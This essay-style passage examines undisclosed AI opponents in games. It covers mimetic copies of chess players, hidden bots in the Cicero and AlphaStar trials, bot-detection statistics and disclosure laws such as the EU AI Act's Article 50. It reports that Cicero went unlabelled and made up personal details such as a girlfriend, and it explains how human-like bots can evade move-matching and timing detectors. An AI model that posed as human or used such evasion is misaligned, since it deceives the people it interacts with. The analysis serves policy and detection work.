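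Someone who mistakes the copy for the real person has an obvious reason to complain. McIlroy-Young and colleagues are more interested in the harms that remain when everyone knows it is a copy, most of which affect the person being copied.

In chess, the most realistic case is preparing for an opponent. Players already study their opponents' published games, but they have to work out themselves what an opponent would do in a new position. A copy of the opponent does this for them. They can try a move, see the reply, take it back and try another, or have a superhuman engine play the copy thousands of times to find its weaknesses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call it an open question whether this beats ordinary preparation. If it does, a tournament is less fair when only some players have such copies. Labelling the copy doesn't help the opponent, who never encounters it and may not know it exists.

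A copy can also replace the person it imitates. Chess champions have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a good enough copy might satisfy some of the same customers. Unlike ordinary automation, which replaces people who do generic work, a mimetic model is valuable because it captures what is distinctive about one person. That person might reasonably want a say in how the model is used and a share of the money.

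A copy can also damage the reputation of the player it imitates. Suppose someone stages the 1975 world championship match that Bobby Fischer forfeited, using copies of Fischer and Anatoly Karpov, and Karpov's copy wins. People may think less of Fischer because of games he never played. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that better copies could make this worse, since people blame a crude copy's mistakes on the software and an accurate copy's mistakes on the player. The personal Maia models often mispredicted their players' moves, so a recognisable copy can still make many choices that the player would not.

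When people train agents to copy their own play, consent is less of a problem and disclosure matters more. A coach could let thousands of students practise against the copy at a discount and charge more for games in person. Students who thought they were playing the coach would be paying for attention they did not get.

### Whether players can agree to it in advance

Researchers have a serious reason to conceal an agent, because people play differently when they know about it. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people marked 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. When people know about the agent, its score depends on how well it copes with extra hostility as well as how well it plays. A researcher who wants to measure only how well it plays has to hide it somehow.

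Asking players for permission at the start of each game would defeat the purpose of hiding the bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that because nobody can un-know that a partner is a machine, people would have to agree beforehand to a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where the jury accepts not knowing who is playing because it leads to better choices. They acknowledge that the screen protects musicians from discrimination, while nobody owes fairness to a bot, and that hiding a bot may conflict with respect for the people who meet it.

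AlphaStar's trial is close to such a policy. Players knew what they were agreeing to, and they could refuse and still play the game. The small number of matches with the program also helped. If a program plays in one match out of 100, players gain little by trying to spot it and will mostly play as usual. But people in the Diplodocus tournament knew that every game contained a program, so they had a reason to look for it.

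Cicero's opponents had agreed to much less. Players can't learn from a general notice about AI research that the ally they are about to spend two hours negotiating with may be a program. The researchers told them afterwards and let them decide whether to publish their conversations, but the players had already spent the time.

Even proper consent creates doubt about everyone, a drawback usually left out of the defence. Suppose half of all partners in a prisoner's dilemma are bots, players know this but can't tell which, and cooperation falls in proportion to the probability that the partner is a bot. On the rates estimated above for the 2019 experiment, bots would get 46% cooperation instead of the 41% they get when disclosed, but people would get 41% instead of 46%. The average is 43.5% either way, so concealment would only move cooperation from people to bots. The same would hold for any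 other share of bots.

Real players may not respond in proportion to the chance that their partner is a bot. Hiding a few bots could raise cooperation overall if players ignore small probabilities, or lower it if a little doubt makes them wary. The experiment didn't test this, because participants were told either that their partner was definitely a person or that it was definitely a bot. The advantage of concealed bots depended on participants being sure, wrongly, that they were playing with a person, and players who knew about a policy of hiding bots wouldn't be sure of that.

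Whether players believe they are playing with a person also changes their experience of the game. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2024 study in which a reply that made people feel heard lost part of its effect once they learned that an AI had written it. This suggests that people care whether anyone was listening, though a defender of concealment can argue that the label spoils something they would otherwise have enjoyed. The more a label would spoil the experience, the more likely players are to object if they find out it was withheld.

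Consent to a research trial also covers only what the person agreed to. Someone who agrees to meet an unlabelled opponent has not agreed to be told invented details of its personal life, such as a girlfriend, and the person a mimetic model imitates is not a party to the agreement. A studio that quietly fills a new online game with bots has a weaker case than DeepMind had. It has no measurement to protect, has set no date for telling the players, and benefits from their belief that the game is popular. It could ask them to opt in, but players who came to meet other people would have little reason to agree.

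## Detecting and disclosing machine players

A player can learn that an unlabelled opponent is a bot if someone detects it from its behaviour or if its operator discloses it. Detection doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but it makes mistakes, and on most sites nearly all the accounts it examines belong to people.

### Why a good detector can accuse mostly people

A detector starts from features, which are measurements of recorded play. Świechowski and Ślęzak list reaction time as a feature that separates bots from people in video games, and note that bots in *Unreal Tournament 2004* often picked up items without looking at them. A classifier trained on games by known people and bots combines the features into a score. The site then flags every account whose score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more people.

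Suppose 1% of a site's 100,000 accounts are bots, and its detector flags 90% of bots (its sensitivity) and 2% of people (its false-alarm rate). It will flag 900 of the 1,000 bots and 1,980 of the 99,000 people. The detector classifies 98% of all accounts correctly, but only 31% of the accounts it flags are bots.

If b is the share of accounts that are bots, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots is

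sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

When few players are bots, the share of flagged players who are bots depends far more on a detector's false alarm rate than on its detection rate. Suppose 1% of players are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of people. About 31% of the players it flags would be bots. Catching every bot would raise that share only to 34%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% instead would raise it to 90%.

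A site can also run the detector only on accounts that other players have reported. If 200 of 1,000 reported accounts are bots, the same detector flags 180 bots and 16 people, so 92% of the flagged accounts are bots. The true share is probably lower, because players tend to report people who play unusually well or oddly, and these are the people a detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

### A classifier for a tactical game

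Świechowski and Ślęzak built a classifier for *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based game in which two players each command up to four soldiers. One part of their neural network receives six map layers showing features such as obstacles, teleporters and both sides' soldiers with their health. Another part receives ten numbers for each player, including damage dealt, friendly fire and grenades used. The network processes up to the last 250 states of a game in order, so it can pick up patterns that develop over time.

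| Input | F1, averaged over people and bots | "Human" verdicts that were right | People it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and numbers | 0.92 | 87% | 81% |
| Numbers only | 0.88 | 75% | 79% |
| Maps only | 0.59 | 61% | 57% |

The F1 score combines precision P, here the share of "human" verdicts that were right, with recall R, the share of people the classifier recognised:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

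The full network's F1 is 0.84 for people. The 0.92 in the table is the average of this and the F1 for bots, which must therefore be almost 1. Bots were easy to classify correctly partly because they were so common, playing on both sides in 96% of the 93,195 recorded matches.

An earlier classifier for the same game, which used 20 summary numbers per match and learned from only 800 matches, scored 0.58. The new network reached 0.88 without the maps, so most of the improvement must come from tracking the numbers throughout the match, having far more data, or both, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

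A recall of 81% also means that the classifier mistook 19% of people for bots. At that rate, a site with 99,000 human accounts would wrongly flag about 18,800 of them. People were rare in the training data, which favored labeling uncertain cases as bots. No sensible site would use the classifier this way, since it could require stronger evidence or combine results from several games. But a high F1 score on data full of bots is a poor guide to how many people a detector would wrongly flag where nearly everyone is human.

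The classifier had a higher success rate than the human judges described earlier, who were right in 60% of the chess games and up to 84% of the navigation pairs, but nobody asked people to judge the *Tactical Troops* matches. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a success rate of 74% for *Pac-Man* but warn against comparing results across games. The bots in the *Tactical Troops* matches were also not designed to imitate people. They scored possible orders by a formula and then ran a tree search of about 30,000 iterations per turn, so the classifier only had to distinguish people from a program with its own style of play.

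#### Whether games that are hard to imitate are easy to police

Świechowski and Ślęzak propose, as an open hypothesis, that the harder it is to build human-like agents for a game, the easier it is to tell bots from people in it. A game with free movement and dozens of weapons gives a bot many more ways to behave unlike a person than noughts and crosses, where players have very few choices.

Chess fits this so far, since a chess judge sees little besides the moves, and Maia passed for human about as often as a weak player did. But Maia was also feasible because Lichess has an enormous archive of human games. A new game may be hard to imitate because little human play has been recorded, in which case the detector also lacks examples. Świechowski and Ślęzak had only 3,528 matches that included a human player.

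How easily a judge can detect a machine also depends on how much play the judge sees. Random choices are a legitimate strategy in rock-paper-scissors, so a judge may be unable to tell a person from a random program after five rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, most people would probably fall into patterns that the program avoids.

The hypothesis that bots are easy to detect in games where human-like ones are hard to build could also become circular. It would be true by definition if "human-like" meant only that detectors fail. A proper test would hold constant the effort spent on agents and on detectors, then compare games.

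### When the bot plays like a person

Chess sites forbid players to take moves from an engine, and an obvious way to detect cheating is to measure how often a player's moves match an engine's. If players rated 1500 choose the engine's favourite move 40% of the time and an account at that rating does so 70% of the time, the account looks suspicious. But this test would miss a program that accurately imitates players rated 1500, because it has learned to make their mistakes and would also choose the engine's favourite move about 40% of the time.

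A strong program can also be hard to detect from its moves. With search, Allie gained hundreds of rating points while matching human moves about as often as before, so a program's strength need not show in most of its moves. It would show in the program's results, but a talented newcomer could have similar results.

Detectors can also use timing, habits and account data. People take longer over some decisions than others, and in fast games they have physical limits on how quickly they can react. They also have lasting habits, such as the kinds of mistakes an individual chess player keeps making, whereas a program that imitates many players has no single person's habits to repeat. Site operators can see account data that opponents can't, such as how many hours an account plays without a break and which other accounts sign in from the same place.

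None of these is conclusive. Someone who plays with adaptive equipment may have unusual timing, and siblings may share a computer. Models can also learn human timing, as Allie did. A site therefore has to combine weak evidence from many games. If the behavior seen in each game is twice as likely from a bot as from a human, ten games multiply the odds that the player is a bot by 2^10, or 1,024. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, that gives a probability of about 91%.

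This calculation treats the games as independent evidence, but an unusual person's games aren't independent. Whatever made the first game look suspicious will still be there in the tenth, so more games can increase the detector's confidence in a false accusation. That is a good reason to ask a flagged player for an explanation, or for different evidence, before banning them.

### The European rule

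Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people interacting directly with an AI system know it is an AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions a grace period only for marking AI-generated content, and that period ended on 2 December.

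The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions, so the obligations seem to cover opponents that exchange only chess moves or gunfire with a player and never chat. The opponent must count as an AI system, however, and the Commission excludes simple rule-based responses, so a crude scripted bot may not be covered.

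The main exception applies when the AI is obvious. The Commission's example is a character in a single-player game, provided that the game makes it clear that nobody else can take part and that all users, including vulnerable ones, would realise they are dealing with an AI. The draft's example was broader, covering such characters in "a videogame", as quoted by Video Games Europe (2026), an industry association. The final version does not give multiplayer games that assurance. In the commentary *Same NPC, different rules*, games lawyer Lejman concludes that a character may need a label if players could mistake it for another player.

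Video Games Europe had asked the Commission to exempt games altogether. It argued that players know game worlds are fictional, and that repeated labels would impair play and soon go unnoticed. The first argument is convincing for scenery and fictional creatures, but not for multiplayer opponents, because a player can know that the battlefield is invented and still be wrong about whether an opponent is human. The second argument is stronger, but the Commission thinks a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough.

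A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a general statement that a website uses AI. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A Diplomacy agent that claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend would probably not meet these requirements.

Systems that serve only scientific research are exempt. The Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Trials like those of Cicero and AlphaStar might therefore qualify, subject to research ethics and data protection law, but a bot that fills empty places in a commercial game would not.

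The duty to disclose falls on the provider, usually the company that offers the system under its own name. It doesn't cover a player who secretly copies moves from an engine, because the opponent is then interacting with a person who passes on the program's output, and the Commission doesn't count that as direct interaction with the program. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

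### American state laws

American states have written narrower rules, and none of the three below was designed for game opponents.

| Law | When it applies | Who must disclose | An ordinary game opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Someone uses a bot to mislead a person in order to make a sale or influence a vote | Whoever uses the bot | Not covered |
| Maine, 2025 | A consumer in a commercial dealing could reasonably think they are dealing with a person | Whoever uses the technology | Possibly covered in a paid game |
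| Connecticut, 2026 | An AI converses like a person and can sustain a relationship | The operator | Not covered if it can't converse |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated. A game account can fit that definition, but the law applies only when someone uses the bot with intent to deceive people about the content of a communication for one of the two purposes in the table. It might cover a bot that poses as a fellow player and recommends an in-game purchase, but not one that just plays. Clear disclosure protects the person using the bot from liability, and the law puts no duty on the platform. A bill to amend it, the California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

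The Maine Legislature's (2025) statute is broader because it covers chatbots and "any other computer technology" and doesn't require an intent to deceive. A clear and conspicuous notice satisfies it. It is less clear whether a match in a paid game counts as trade with a consumer.

Connecticut's law is one of a newer group of laws on AI companions. Twelve states had passed such laws by July 2026, according to *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026). In Connecticut, if a reasonable person would take the companion for a human, the operator must display a constant notice or repeat one every three hours (every hour for minors). The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human.

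Connecticut's law on AI companions exempts a chatbot in a video game only if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or unrelated topics. This condition is hard to meet for a character that talks freely. Irvin and colleagues give the example of an AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, which players manipulated into swearing almost as soon as it appeared. National Law Review's *Oregon Joins the AI Companion Wagon* (2026) describes a similar exemption in an Oregon law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and Nebraska have no exemption for games, but all these laws are about AI companions, which a silent opponent does not resemble.

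### Labels on a platform

Lichess lets programs play through special accounts that show the word BOT beside the name. The owner must register the account as a bot before it has played any games, and can't change it back. The rules for ordinary accounts make no exception for engines that play in a human style, so Maia needs the label as much as Stockfish does.

This rule covers silent opponents, and it applies whether or not anyone is selling anything or a player would be fooled. It hasn't prevented research. Maia's ratings and Allie's 7,483 games came from people who could see they were playing a program. Such trials can't measure how people would have treated the same program if they had thought it was human, and in some experiments people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine.

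### The bots that remain hidden

Disclosure works best for bots whose owners are willing to comply. Players can avoid labelled bots, seek them out for practice, or adjust their expectations. Cheats have no reason to apply for a label, so the site still needs a detector, and successful labelling makes detection harder.

In the example above, suppose the owners of 900 of the 1,000 bots label them. The detector must then find 100 hidden bots among 99,000 people. With the same error rates, it flags 90 of those bots and still flags 1,980 people, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 31% to about 4%. Players are better off because they meet far fewer hidden bots, but each flag is much less reliable. Players may also come to treat the absence of a label as proof that an opponent is human, which would help the remaining hidden bots.

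A "BOT" label also leaves out much that a player might want to know, such as whether the program is an imitator of beginners or a superhuman engine, and whether it copies a particular person who never agreed to it. Nor does the label fit a person who plays most of a game alone but uses an engine for two moves. Lichess treats that as cheating, but both a label and a detector trained on whole games by bots could easily miss it, because the account has a human owner and most of its moves are human.
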